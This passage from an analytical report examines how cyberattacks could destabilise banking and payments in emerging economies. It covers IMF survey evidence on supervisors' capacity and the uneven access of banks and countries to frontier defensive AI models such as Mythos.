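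An outage can leave banks and firms unable to pay their bills without reducing the total amount of money in the system. If bank A cannot pay bank B, A has more than it expected and B has less by the same amount, but B may still have bills due that day. Normally B could borrow from A, but that loan also has to go through a payment system. Similarly, a wholesaler whose customers cannot pay may be unable to pay drivers or suppliers, even though everyone involved has money in the bank.

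Banknotes are different, because notes that customers keep at home do leave the banks. Let L be a bank's stock of notes, w the amount customers withdraw each day, and d the amount they pay in. If w is larger than d, the stock lasts for T days:

T = L / (w − d)

In an invented example, a bank holds notes worth 8% of its deposits, and customers normally withdraw 3% and pay in 3% a day. When electronic payments fail, people want more notes and hold on to them longer. If daily withdrawals rise to 4% and payments in fall to 2%, the notes run out after four days. If customers still have another way to pay, withdrawals might stay at 3% and payments in fall only to 2.5%, and the notes would last 16 days. A substitute such as Ghana's wallets can therefore help more than a larger stock of notes. Without a substitute, doubling the stock to 16% would add only four days.

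Withdrawal limits, like those in Ghana, work by lowering w. They also slow thieves, which was part of their purpose, but they may frighten people who had not yet thought of withdrawing money.

The central bank can also deliver more notes or lend to banks that are short of funds. Delivery is easiest when branches are close together and near the central bank's stores of notes. In a large country with poor roads and thousands of rural mobile money agents, cash may take days to reach the people who need it.

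### From an outage to a run

In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw because they expect others to do so first. An outage can look like the start of a bank failure, because customers who can't access their accounts can't tell whether the bank has a technical problem or has run out of money.

The best evidence on how depositors react comes from the IMF's April 2024 report, which found "modest and somewhat persistent" deposit outflows at smaller banks after a cyberattack, and no significant run caused by one up to that time. These banks were all in the United States. The deposit figures, which come from a council of American bank regulators, are quarterly, so they could easily miss a run in which depositors withdrew their money and returned it two weeks later.

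Applying the result to Ghana or Bangladesh requires several assumptions, including one about deposit insurance. The American scheme covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most customers of a small bank have little reason to rush to withdraw their money. Ghana's scheme began in 2019 with a limit of GH¢6,250 at banks, barely more than the average bank-to-bank transfer in October 2026. Depositors with less protection might well react more strongly than the American ones did. Insurance also pays out only when a bank fails, so it doesn't help a customer who needs to buy food during an outage.

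The American result also comes from attacks on individual banks, whose customers could move their money to another bank nearby, keeping it in the banking system. When a shared provider fails, nearby banks may be offline too, and the obvious alternatives are cash, goods or foreign currency. But customers can react only to attacks they hear about, so weak disclosure rules may keep deposits in place for a while. A belief that the government would never let a state-owned bank fail may do the same. The American figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of outflows in an EMDE, and could be too high or too low.

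IMF staff examined 836 cyber incidents at listed companies in many industries between January 2012 and May 2023. Share prices fell most after disruptions to networks or websites, and small firms lost more than large ones. The larger falls after disruptions fit the idea that an outage can damage confidence more than stolen data does, though depositors may not react as shareholders do.

Ghana's depositors had more reason than most to be nervous, because the central bank had revoked the licences of nine banks, 347 microfinance companies and other institutions between 2017 and 2020. So far, though, there is no sign that the November attacks caused a run. The working wallets probably helped, and the central bank's statement that nothing suggested anyone had touched customers' deposits may have helped too. The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026)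 also reports a central bank official's assurance that the institutions must bear all operational losses themselves.

### Central bank lending and the currency

A central bank can stop a run by lending sound banks its own currency, which it can create without limit. But if depositors use the money to buy dollars or other foreign currency, which the central bank cannot create, it must either sell its reserves or let the exchange rate fall.

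Suppose a country has $20 billion in bank deposits and $4 billion in foreign reserves. If depositors move a tenth of their money into dollars, they need $2 billion, half the reserves. A fall in the currency would then raise the price of imported fuel and food and make foreign debts harder to repay. Depositors who lost confidence in an American bank would move their money to other dollar assets, without putting comparable strain on the currency. An emerging economy with large reserves, such as China, would also cope easily. The danger is greatest where reserves are small and people already keep savings in dollars.

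The IMF's October 2026 stability report adds to the May warning. In their summary of the report, Vamvakidis and Wu warn that an incident at a large bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could spread through the financial system. They write that recent global shocks have reduced the buffers of emerging and developing economies, leaving them less able to absorb stress, and they advise these countries to rebuild buffers while borrowing conditions are still easy.

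Vamvakidis and Wu make these points separately and do not estimate what a cyberattack would cost a country with depleted reserves. The points are still naturally connected, because a country that has spent reserves on expensive energy can't use them if its payment system fails. But the extra interest EMDEs pay over advanced economies was still fairly low in October, so investors did not seem to expect trouble soon.

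### Ogden's argument about small institutions

In *(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save*, Timothy Ogden (2026) is more worried about the bottom of the financial system than the top. He argues that people used to have a good reason to think about new technology in poor countries later, because those countries depended on it less. He thinks this is no longer true in finance. Nearly four in five adults worldwide now have a formal account. Providers could reach poor customers only because digital accounts are much cheaper to run than cash, and in the process the providers became connected. A rural microfinance institution, which makes small loans and sometimes takes savings, has an account at a larger bank, which is linked to a still larger one.

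Ogden argues that attacks now cost almost nothing, so even small lenders in rural South Asia should expect one. Each of these lenders could also give attackers a way into the institutions above it. Ogden therefore considers the threat to whole systems more urgent than the scams against individuals that the financial inclusion industry has focused on.

Thieves still have to launder what they steal, so the claim about cost is more convincing when applied to attackers who want to cause disruption or are only curious. Ogden describes the response in low- and middle-income countries as practically zero, which is hard to reconcile with Brazil's transfer caps or India's public warnings.

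Less evidence supports the idea that attacks will spread from small institutions to large ones. An intruder at a microfinance lender can send payments in the lender's name, but usually only up to the balance of the lender's account. Breaking into a larger bank's own systems would require another flaw. In Brazil, the thieves entered through a provider that many institutions shared, and in India, the damage did not spread beyond the provider. These cases suggest that a national problem is more likely to start at a shared supplier than to spread from small banks to larger ones.

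Ogden's point about who gets hurt does not depend on that. Customers of the 300 affected Indian banks made up a tiny share of national payments, but a farmer whose only account was at one of them could not use electronic money during the outage. Small lenders can seldom afford a second provider, and many are not banks and cannot borrow from the central bank. The authorities might sensibly restore the largest institutions first, but the poorest customers could then wait longest.

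### Does the absence of a crisis prove much?

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis in any country, rich or poor. Attackers have hit banks, providers and central banks for many years, and each time the authorities have disconnected the damaged part and restarted it. This record is evidence that such attacks can be contained. Banks usually remain solvent during an outage, which gives depositors a reason to come back.

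The IMF's work on extreme losses gives some grounds for caution. In April 2024 it estimated that such losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. This is roughly the largest loss at one firm that a country in the sample should expect once in ten years. The IMF's model of each country's worst yearly loss draws on 6,949 losses recorded between 2012 and 2022. It uses a standard formula for extremes, in which M is that worst loss relative to firms' average operating income:

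P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The parameter μ sets the general level of losses, σ sets their spread, and ξ determines how common very large losses are. In the main version of the model, ξ is 1.32. When ξ is 1 or more, the model's average loss is infinite, because rare, enormous losses outweigh all the others. Real losses cannot be infinite, and this version uses only 46 yearly maximums, nearly all from rich countries, so the exact value of ξ is unreliable. But if cyber losses roughly follow this pattern, one or two events could cause most of the damage in a century, and a decade without a very large loss would be normal.

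A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion, that the past record rules out a high annual risk of a systemic cyber crisis but not a low one. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of seeing no crisis in 20 years would be about two in three. The record also comes almost entirely from the years before AI made attacks faster and cheaper.

Ghana's recent figures suggest that past losses can be a poor guide to future ones. The country's Cyber Security Authority recorded 4,938 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, before the November attacks, compared with 4,604 in all of 2025. Losses rose much more, from GH¢22 million to GH¢26 million (reports differ) in 2025 to GH¢209.7 million in those nine months.

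Cash also offers protection, because a failure of electronic payments does less harm where most people still pay with notes, as they do in some of the poorest EMDEs. Even in Ghana, 55% of users still paid in cash for about half their transactions, according to a survey by the AfricaNenda Foundation. But notes come from banks, and banks need working systems to know whose money they are handing out. Lesotho's banks lost access to the national payment system regardless of how their customers paid.

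The protection also shrinks as people stop using cash, often before their country has built a second payment system or large reserves. The countries most exposed to a payment failure are therefore likely to be those where phones have recently replaced cash for wages and shopping, and where one system handles nearly all of these payments, rather than the poorest countries.

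## What the IMF's surveys show about financial supervisors

In India, Brazil and Ghana, authorities limited the damage by disconnecting providers, capping transfers and telling banks what to fix. An authority can do this only if it learns of the attack in time, knows which institutions depend on what was damaged, and has the power to give orders. In 2021 and 2023 the IMF surveyed central banks and supervisors, mainly in poorer countries, about abilities like these.

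*Strengthening Cybersecurity* (Ravikumar 2025) reports the survey results, which are the most direct evidence for the June Note's claim that supervisors in EMDEs have less capacity. Ravikumar later co-wrote both the Note and the May 2026 post.

### Who answered, and how

The IMF sent the questionnaire to authorities in 90 mostly low- and lower-middle-income countries that it had invited to its annual cybersecurity workshop. The questionnaire had 42 questions, nearly all multiple choice, on seven themes: strategy and governance, regulation and supervision, response and recovery, information sharing and incident reporting, deterrence of crime, analysis of risks to financial stability, and training. Fifty-three authorities replied in 2021 and 74 in 2023, but only 32 replied both times.

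Poorer countries made up a larger share of respondents in the second survey: low- and lower-middle-income countries sent 26 of the 53 replies in 2021 and 47 of the 74 in 2023. The number from fragile and conflict-affected states rose from 8 to 14. A change between the two years can therefore reflect who answered as much as what supervisors did. The number of authorities that dealt with cyber risk ad hoc, without specialists, rose from 9 to 22, probably because many of the new respondents had never had a specialist team rather than because many supervisors disbanded theirs within two years. Progress is better judged from the 32 authorities that answered both surveys, although the full 2023 group gives a better picture of how things stood that year.

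Respondents did not have to supply documents to support their answers, and the IMF told them that the questionnaire was "not an assessment of the jurisdiction's cyber capabilities or maturity". Supervisors may have wanted to look competent, which would make the results too favourable. But the IMF also told them that it would use the answers to develop tools for building capacity, so supervisors who hoped for help had a reason to admit gaps. If some of the 16 countries that did not reply in 2023 lacked the staff to fill in the form, the actual situation is worse than the published results suggest.

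The IMF does not appear to have published a later survey round. *Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* (Gaidosch, Islam and colleagues, January 2026) still used the 2023 answers.

### What supervisors lacked in 2023

Nine of the survey's results are relevant to how well a supervisor could help contain a fast attack. The percentages below are shares of all respondents in each year.

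| What the authority or country had | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber strategy for the financial sector | 40% | 47% |
| Specialised cyber risk unit | 50% | 46% |
| Legal power to inspect third-party providers | 42% | 49% |
| Mandatory testing regime managed by the authorities | 9% | 22% |
| Process for handling incidents at supervised firms | not given | 70% |
| Systematic information sharing among financial firms | 12% | 28% |
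| Dedicated incident reporting regime | 43% | 49% |
| Map of the sector's technology dependencies | 9% | 8% |
| Plan that covers building cyber supervisors' skills | 47% | 55% |

Suppose an attacker uses the same exploit against ten banks, starting on a new one every three hours. If the first bank reports the break-in and the supervisor warns the others within five hours, eight banks still have a chance to take the vulnerable server offline. If the warning comes the next evening, all ten will already have been attacked. When attacks took weeks to prepare, a slow report could still protect other banks.

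Such a warning requires a rule that makes the first bank report and a channel that reaches the others. In 2023, 49% of respondents had a dedicated regime for reporting cyber incidents. Some of the rest required banks to report them under general rules on operational risk, but 11% had no reporting arrangement. Only about 28% said that financial firms in their country systematically shared information with each other, so at most about 28% had both a reporting rule and a sharing channel. That figure may be slightly too low, because an authority whose banks mostly belonged to an international sharing network had to choose an answer that began with "No". Still, almost 40% knew of no sharing arrangement.

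About a third of authorities left the tracking of new threats to individual initiative, mostly without coordination, while 23% had a full-time officer or similar for it, up from 10% in 2021. A warning from abroad, like the bulletins CERT-In issued about AI-assisted thefts, could easily go unread for days at an authority that relies on individual initiative.

In 2023, 29.7% of authorities had no process for dealing with incidents at the firms they supervise. In a theft like the one through C&M Software in Brazil, an authority without a process would first have to work out who could order the provider to disconnect its clients, while money was still leaving the accounts. Among authorities that had one, the most common approach was to follow the firm's recovery from a distance (61%), and only a third got involved on site.

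C-Edge and C&M were outside providers that each served many small institutions. Of the supervisors surveyed, 49% had the legal power to inspect such providers, 24% did not, and 27% said it was unclear. The last group may be in the most difficult position, because a provider resisting an inspection could dispute the supervisor's powers when time is short. Cyber rules applied to banks in nearly every country that answered, but to third-party providers in only a quarter.

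Only 8% of respondents, about six authorities, had a cyber map, which identifies the main technologies and services in the financial sector and the connections between institutions and their providers. Without one, a supervisor may discover which banks depend on a provider only when their payments start to fail, and cannot easily tell in advance what share of the country's payments the provider handles. Sixty per cent did not have the information to draw a map, and 28% did not know how many of their financial institutions had moved work to the cloud.

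Another 31% expected to finish a map within a year, though such expectations deserve some scepticism. In 2021, about a fifth of respondents expected to have a national cyber strategy within twelve months, but two years later the number of repeat respondents with one had not changed.

The share of authorities that ran a mandatory testing regime more than doubled, from 9.4% to 21.6%. A further 18% required tests and gave guidance on how to do them, 32% required them without guidance, and 28% only encouraged them. Almost three-quarters required some testing, but many left the quality of the tests to the banks.

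Testing lets a bank find its weaknesses before an attacker does. Gaidosch and colleagues write that it is imprudent to consider any system secure unless someone has tested whether intruders can get in. The most demanding tests, such as the Bank of England's CBEST, imitate the methods of real attackers. Ravikumar calls these tests elaborate and expensive, and says that testing in EMDEs typically consists of automated vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.

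That difference may matter less than it seems for now. Attackers in autumn 2026 mostly exploited weaknesses that good security practice would have removed, and a routine scan finds many of those. A poor country could gain more from requiring every bank to scan its systems weekly than from running one sophisticated test of its largest bank each year. Scans will be less useful if better tools let criminals regularly find new flaws.

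In 2023, 46% of the authorities the IMF surveyed had a specialised cyber unit, 24% borrowed staff from their own IT departments, and 30% relied on generalists. Specialised units were much rarer in low-income countries. The 46% includes units outside the supervision department, and counting only units within that department gives a lower share. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported an earlier IMF finding that 68% of authorities in 51 countries had no specialised unit within supervision. That finding apparently came from the 2021 survey, in which half had a unit of some kind.

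Few authorities could train their own specialists quickly. In 2023, 44.6% had no formal plan to develop cyber supervisors' skills, and only 17.6% had a plan specifically for these supervisors. Nearly all authorities used free webinars and online courses.

Gaidosch and colleagues recommend at least two people for cyber risk even in small jurisdictions, so that they can check each other's judgement. Even two may be hard to find and keep, since the paper describes supervisors that cannot fill approved posts and have difficulty keeping the people they train. Experienced generalists can do some of the work, such as examining how a bank's board manages cyber risk, and outside audit firms can fill gaps for a while. Neither fully replaces someone who can tell whether a bank's account of its own defences is believable.

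Staff shortages weaken most of the other items in the table, because authorities need staff to read the reports they require and to use their powers to inspect providers. More than a quarter of the authorities did not examine cyber risk on site, although only 7% had no rules on the subject. Gaidosch and colleagues think the supervisor's presence and thoroughness are probably the most important part of supervision.

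The lack of a financial-sector cyber strategy, which 53% of respondents reported, is probably the least urgent gap, because a good incident process, like a strategy, can settle in advance which agency does what. Ravikumar finds that countries with a national cyber strategy also tend to have cyber regulation, and suggests that the strategy makes regulation easier. Another possible explanation is that well-funded governments produce both.

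### The Cybersecurity Preparedness Index

Ravikumar combines 15 of the questions into a Cybersecurity Preparedness Index, which runs from 0 to 5. Each answer earns up to 5 points. Five questions that the IMF regards as foundational have a weight of 10% each: whether the country has dedicated cyber rules, how it organises cyber supervision, how it examines banks on site, whether it has an incident reporting regime, and how it approaches testing. The other ten have a weight of 5% each. If F is the sum of the points on the five foundational questions and R the sum on the other ten, then:

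Index = 0.10 × F + 0.05 × R

A country that averages 3 points on the foundational questions and 1 point on the rest has F = 15 and R = 10, so its score is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0.

The average score rose from 2.8 in 2021 to 3.0 in 2023. Among the 32 countries that answered both times, it rose from 2.9 to 3.3, which suggests that the poorer newcomers held down the overall average. Even the larger rise is fairly small, since a country with no rules on reporting incidents would gain 0.5 just by introducing a dedicated regime.

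Europe's average score rose from 3.3 to 3.6, and Latin America's rose the most, from 2.3 to 3.1. Africa and Asia each averaged below 3 in both years. The published averages imply that the two regions together stayed at roughly 2.9, but most of the new respondents were from these regions, so individual countries may well have improved. Scores were lowest in the poorest countries, and lower in fragile and conflict-affected states than elsewhere.

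Scores varied widely around the averages. In 2023 half of the respondents scored above 3, which Ravikumar treats as reasonable preparedness, and 23% scored above 4. About a fifth scored 2 or less. On these figures, weak supervision is not a general feature of EMDEs, even though the survey concentrated on the poorer ones.

IMF staff used their own judgement to decide how many points each answer earns, and some of their choices are debatable. A country with no dedicated cyber rules gets 2 points if its general risk management rules cover cyber risk, but 3 if it is still writing dedicated rules and expects to publish them within a year, so planned rules can earn more than rules already in force. An authority gets 5 points for analysing the incident reports that banks must send it, but only 2 for going to the bank and directing the response. The IMF may regard such direct intervention as a sign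 of poor preparation, but it might be the more useful ability in a fast attack on a bank that cannot cope.

The index also leaves out cyber maps, information sharing, and threat monitoring, so a country could get a perfect 5 even if its supervisors don't know which banks depend on which provider.

A larger problem is that a country can reach the average score mostly with documents. A hypothetical country could get 5 points each for a national strategy, a financial-sector strategy, dedicated cyber rules, a privacy law, a reporting regime, the power to inspect providers and a training plan. It would get 4 points for requiring banks to test their systems and publishing guidance on how to do it, and the lowest possible mark on everything else. Its score would be 2.8, the 2021 average, even though its supervisors never examine a bank's cyber defences on site and have no process for handling an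 incident.

The index is still useful for tracking one country over time or finding where help might be needed. It is much less suitable for estimating how likely a country's banks are to survive an attack. A score of 3 also means less now than in 2023, because attackers' tools have improved so much that an authority that has not improved since then has fallen behind.

### What reviews of individual countries add

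Gaidosch and colleagues draw on the IMF's work with supervisors in EMDEs rather than on survey answers, and their account largely agrees with the survey. They write that many of these countries now have strong regulations but too little capacity to check that banks follow them, often because they lack money and expertise. Most do not yet have frameworks for reporting incidents or networks for sharing information, and most are still trying to build a dedicated cyber unit. The agreement is reassuring, but the two sources are not fully independent, since Ravikumar also co-wrote this paper. The countries that ask the IMF for help are also likely to be ones that need it.

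The most thorough evidence comes from the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which IMF teams examine a country's financial system and interview officials and firms. Gaidosch and colleagues list 16 assessments between 2020 and 2025 that covered cyber risk in depth. Twelve were of advanced economies, including one of the euro area as a whole. The other four were of Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye and India, all EMDEs with large financial systems. For most other EMDEs, the IMF has relied on questionnaires, and no single measure covers both advanced economies and EMDEs. This makes the word "disproportionately" in the May post much harder to test. The survey shows that many supervisors in EMDEs have large gaps, but it includes no advanced economies for comparison.

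India is the clearest exception to the weak supervision found elsewhere. In its 2025 assessment, the IMF found that the authorities had "advanced cybersecurity risk oversight, especially for banks". They had mapped the financial sector's technology and identified over 100 critical services, which 92% of the survey's respondents had not done two years earlier. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, had been issuing cyber rules since 2016 and had adapted them for small co-operative banks. It had also studied how much banks depended on the same providers.

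The gaps were mostly outside banking. The IMF wanted India to extend its map to payment systems and other infrastructure, rehearse crises that affect several sectors at once, and set consistent targets for how quickly key institutions should recover. RBI's *India* (2025) accepts many of the assessment's recommendations as in line with the authorities' own plans. A few months later, the RBI warned that firms' reliance on a few large IT and cloud companies had left them unable to switch easily, according to The Week's *Adopt risk-based supervision zero-trust approach to curb cyberfrauds RBI* (2025).

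India's supervisors also face two limits that the cyber questionnaire did not cover. The finance ministry can overturn the RBI's decisions about banks, as it did in 2019 when the RBI tried to revoke a small co-operative bank's licence. The RBI also has narrower powers over state-owned banks than over private ones. Both limits could hinder the RBI if it wanted a state-owned bank to replace its managers after a cyber break-in.

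Brazil's central bank has strong powers, as its response to the 2025 thefts showed. However, The Brasilians' *IMF Praises Brazil's Most Popular Payment Method, Pix* (2026) reports that an IMF assessment in July 2026 found staff shortages at the supervisory agencies and recommended that the central bank control its own budget. The IMF's *Brazil* (2026) describes a system that new digital firms have changed a great deal since 2018, so the same supervisors have more to watch. The staffing finding covers supervision in general and does not show how much of the shortage is in cyber risk.

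In an older assessment, *South Africa* (2022), the IMF credits high standards of risk management with preventing significant losses as threats grew. In *Mexico* (2022), it found that rapid digitalisation and close links between institutions had made the country vulnerable, and that cyber incidents had surged. Mexico's central bank was still revising its rules in January 2026, when it opened a consultation on information security at commercial banks, according to Mexico Business News' *Banxico Opens Consultation to Strengthen Financial Cybersecurity* (2026). Ravikumar also says that India, the Philippines, Ghana and Nigeria have issued rules similar to those of Singapore or Canada.

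Rich countries have some of the same problems. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) recommends substantially more cyber staff at the financial regulator, the central bank and the national cyber security centre. It also recommends extending rules beyond banks, much as the IMF advised India. The IMF's *France* (2025), by contrast, judges the country's supervision effective, with four dedicated teams. A staff shortage is probably less serious in Switzerland, where several specialised agencies share the work, than in a country where generalists cover cyber risk alongside other duties. These reviews suggest that the average EMDE supervisor is likely weaker than the average rich-country supervisor, but they cannot show by how much.

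### From supervision to security

There is little direct evidence on how much good supervision makes banks safer. Firms rarely volunteer information about break-ins, so researchers cannot easily compare losses under strict and lax supervisors. Gaidosch and colleagues call it a "hypothesis" that strong requirements, diligent enforcement and continuous learning make the financial system more resilient. The hypothesis is reasonable, because a bank has more reason to patch its servers if it expects an inspector to ask about unpatched ones than if it expects only a questionnaire.

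Central Banking's *Financial Stability 2025* (2025), based on a survey of central banks, found that attacks had risen in three-fifths of jurisdictions and that central banks without an incident response team reported the highest rate. This may be because weak preparation invites attacks, but it could also be a coincidence among a few respondents, or central banks without a team may lack other protections that matter more.

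The recent attacks in India and Ghana show that rules do not guarantee security. Attacks hurt banks in both countries, even though India had some of the most advanced oversight of any EMDE and Ghana had cyber rules and required tests well before November 2026. The rules may still have helped, since nobody knows how many banks would have failed to recover without them.

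## Who can use advanced AI for defence

Banks can defend themselves with the same kind of AI that attackers use. Adrian and colleagues list poorer access to the most advanced defensive tools among the reasons EMDEs may be worse off. This matters less for some of the most useful defensive tasks, which do not need a frontier model.

### What a defender gains

Frontier models help defenders most by finding flaws before attackers do. A bank or its vendor gives the model a program's source code, and the model looks for places where the program mishandles input. It can then test a suspected flaw on an isolated copy and draft a patch. Owners of bespoke software have an advantage because they can give the model code that an attacker would have to steal. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so organisations with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- or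 critical-severity flaws within about two months.

AI can also sort alerts. Suppose a bank's monitoring system raises 2,000 alerts a day, two of them real attacks, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 333 hours. If a model flags both attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 102 alerts remain, and three analysts can check those in a shift. But a bank that checks only the flagged alerts could miss an attack that the model fails to flag.

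Banks can also use AI to decide which patches to install first. A model can compare the waiting patches with a list of the bank's machines and prioritise those for internet-facing servers with flaws that attackers already exploit. This helps most when a team receives more patches than it can test.

Software learns each customer's normal payment patterns and holds back payments that do not fit, such as large sums released at three in the morning by a newly added approver. This kind of check might have stopped some of the thefts in India in which attackers altered approval relationships. State Bank of India already uses AI to manage fraud risk and process its large volume of computer logs, according to AskFuzz, which cites Business Standard.

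Banks were using ordinary machine learning against fraud long before Mythos Preview existed, and cheaper models can sort alerts. Restricted access therefore matters much more for finding flaws in code than for other defensive work.

### What it needs besides the model

Training a fraud model requires past transactions with the fraudulent ones marked. Ranking patches requires an accurate list of the bank's machines and the software on them, and sorting alerts requires logs from all the main systems in one place. Many small banks have none of these. Adrian and colleagues accept that data, integration and governance are uneven across firms and countries, so defensive AI may not fully offset the advantage AI gives attackers. They also warn that AI systems can create new weaknesses. Attackers would have reason to target a tool with permission to read a bank's logs and change its network settings.

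The cost of using the model may be less of an obstacle than it seems. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, and Anthropic set the launch price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. For a program of a million lines, or about 10 million tokens, having the model read all the code 20 times would cost $5,000. If it also wrote 10 million tokens, that would add $1,250, for a total of $6,250.

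Checking and fixing the flaws a model reports costs more than finding them. In an invented example, a model reports 200 possible flaws, and an engineer spends half a day checking each one, or 100 days in all. If 60 are real and each takes two days to fix and test, that adds 120 days, bringing the total to 220, about a year's work for one person. Anthropic also describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, rather than finding them. A bank that cannot spare an engineer would be left with a long list of its own weaknesses to keep secret.

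Some defences also need permission to act on their own. In the Dutch break-in, nobody responded to the alarm for more than seven hours, and a tool allowed to disconnect the server by itself could have ended the intrusion within minutes. But the same tool could cut off a payment system because of a false alarm, so a bank needs someone who can decide in advance what the tool may disconnect.

### Project Glasswing, step by step

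Anthropic's main programme of restricted access is Project Glasswing. It launched on 7 April 2026 with 12 partners: Anthropic itself, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

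Members use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They do not receive its files, so Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named at first. Other American banks, including Morgan Stanley, soon followed (techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*). In mid-April, Anthropic said it would bring Mythos to British financial institutions within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Japan's three largest banks gained access in May (FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*).

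Banks in other rich countries had to wait for access. Payment Expert (2026) reported on 19 May that the US government had intervened, citing national security, after weeks of talks between Anthropic and European banks. It also reported its understanding that the testing group included no European institution. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that even the Federal Reserve, which had helped to convene the April meeting about the model, had no access to it for at least three months. In the first months, then, the divide was between a few dozen selected organisations and everyone else, rather than between rich and poor countries.

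On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on, and the group also included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring organisations with that reach is a sensible way to do the most good with limited places, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Ghana has about 35 million people and Lesotho a little over two million, so an attack on software that runs either country's entire payment system would affect far fewer than 100 million.

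Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview (Techzine). Mythos 5 returned in late June, first to around 100 American organisations, and the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

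The order lasted less than three weeks, but it changed the risk for banks outside the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also affected cyber defenders in partner countries. A bank that had built its alert system on one of these models would have lost it overnight. Foreign banks have since begun using several AI providers because they fear another cut-off, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. Large banks can afford to do this, but a small bank that has already paid to connect one model to its systems may not be able to pay to connect another.

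OpenAI responded to Mythos Preview with its own cyber models, GPT-5.4-Cyber and 5.5-Cyber, which Adrian and colleagues describe as broadly similar in capability. Payment Expert contrasts the two companies and describes OpenAI as allowing hands-on experimentation. But both companies are subject to the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Using both suppliers would therefore protect a bank in Nairobi if one company failed, but the US government could still restrict its access to both.

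### Which EMDEs got in

India is the only EMDE that press reports name among the countries in the June expansion. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 countries, attributed to a person familiar with the matter, and the 13 besides India are advanced economies. Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria, Indonesia and Kenya are not on the list. It may be incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries and did not name them.

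India had made several early requests for access to Anthropic's Mythos. In April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and the company behind the payment app Paytm pressed Anthropic for it (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)). The NPCI was seeking access together with a few banks, according to The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). Anthropic told Indian authorities that the US government would decide, so the foreign ministry took up the matter with Washington (ThePrint's *Mythos risk prompts India to test for financial software flaws* (2026)). Few other EMDEs have as much diplomatic weight as India.

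It is unclear what access India got to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Free Press Journal relays reports that a single-digit number of Indian entities, public and private, got access in June. But that month the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said that to the best of his knowledge access "has not yet been given" (Infinity Compliance's *RBI says it is fully prepared for Anthropic’s frontier AI model Mythos*). Both could be true if Anthropic had selected the entities but they had not yet met its security requirements, or if none of them was a bank. An undated headline, Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears*, suggests that Indian authorities blocked banks from using the model at some stage.

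Indian officials also pressed Anthropic to host its models in India, arguing that banks should not depend on AI systems hosted abroad, for legal as well as security reasons (Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*). Tech Observer's *RBI consults global regulators over Anthropic Claude Mythos risks* identifies a conflict between the model's American servers and a 2018 RBI rule that keeps payment data in India. The rule is a serious obstacle to using a foreign model to monitor live payments. It matters less for checking source code, which need not contain customer data, although a bank may be just as unwilling to send its code abroad.

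Anthropic's head in India told a conference that the NPCI has since begun building an AI platform on Claude, Mathrubhumi reported. Businesses and developers can use the platform to create their own services. This use of Claude is ordinary commercial use and does not show that the NPCI has access to Mythos.

In South Africa, the chief executive of Capitec said the bank was seeking early access (TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*), but no public report shows whether it succeeded. Poorer countries hardly appear even among those asking for access. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian research institute IDSA, names the United States, Canada, the EU, the UK, Germany, South Korea and India as examples of places whose financial leaders expressed concern and interest in access. A central bank without a cyber specialist might not know what to ask for.

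Authorities without access to Mythos may still learn from its findings. In May Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on vulnerabilities the model had found, after requests linked to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities (McCann (2026), in *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Global Financial Security Concerns*). These briefings can warn a country about flaws in widely used software, but not about flaws in local programs that Mythos has not been used to check.

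### What was available by December

Access had become much easier by the end of 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is generally available with strong cyber safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

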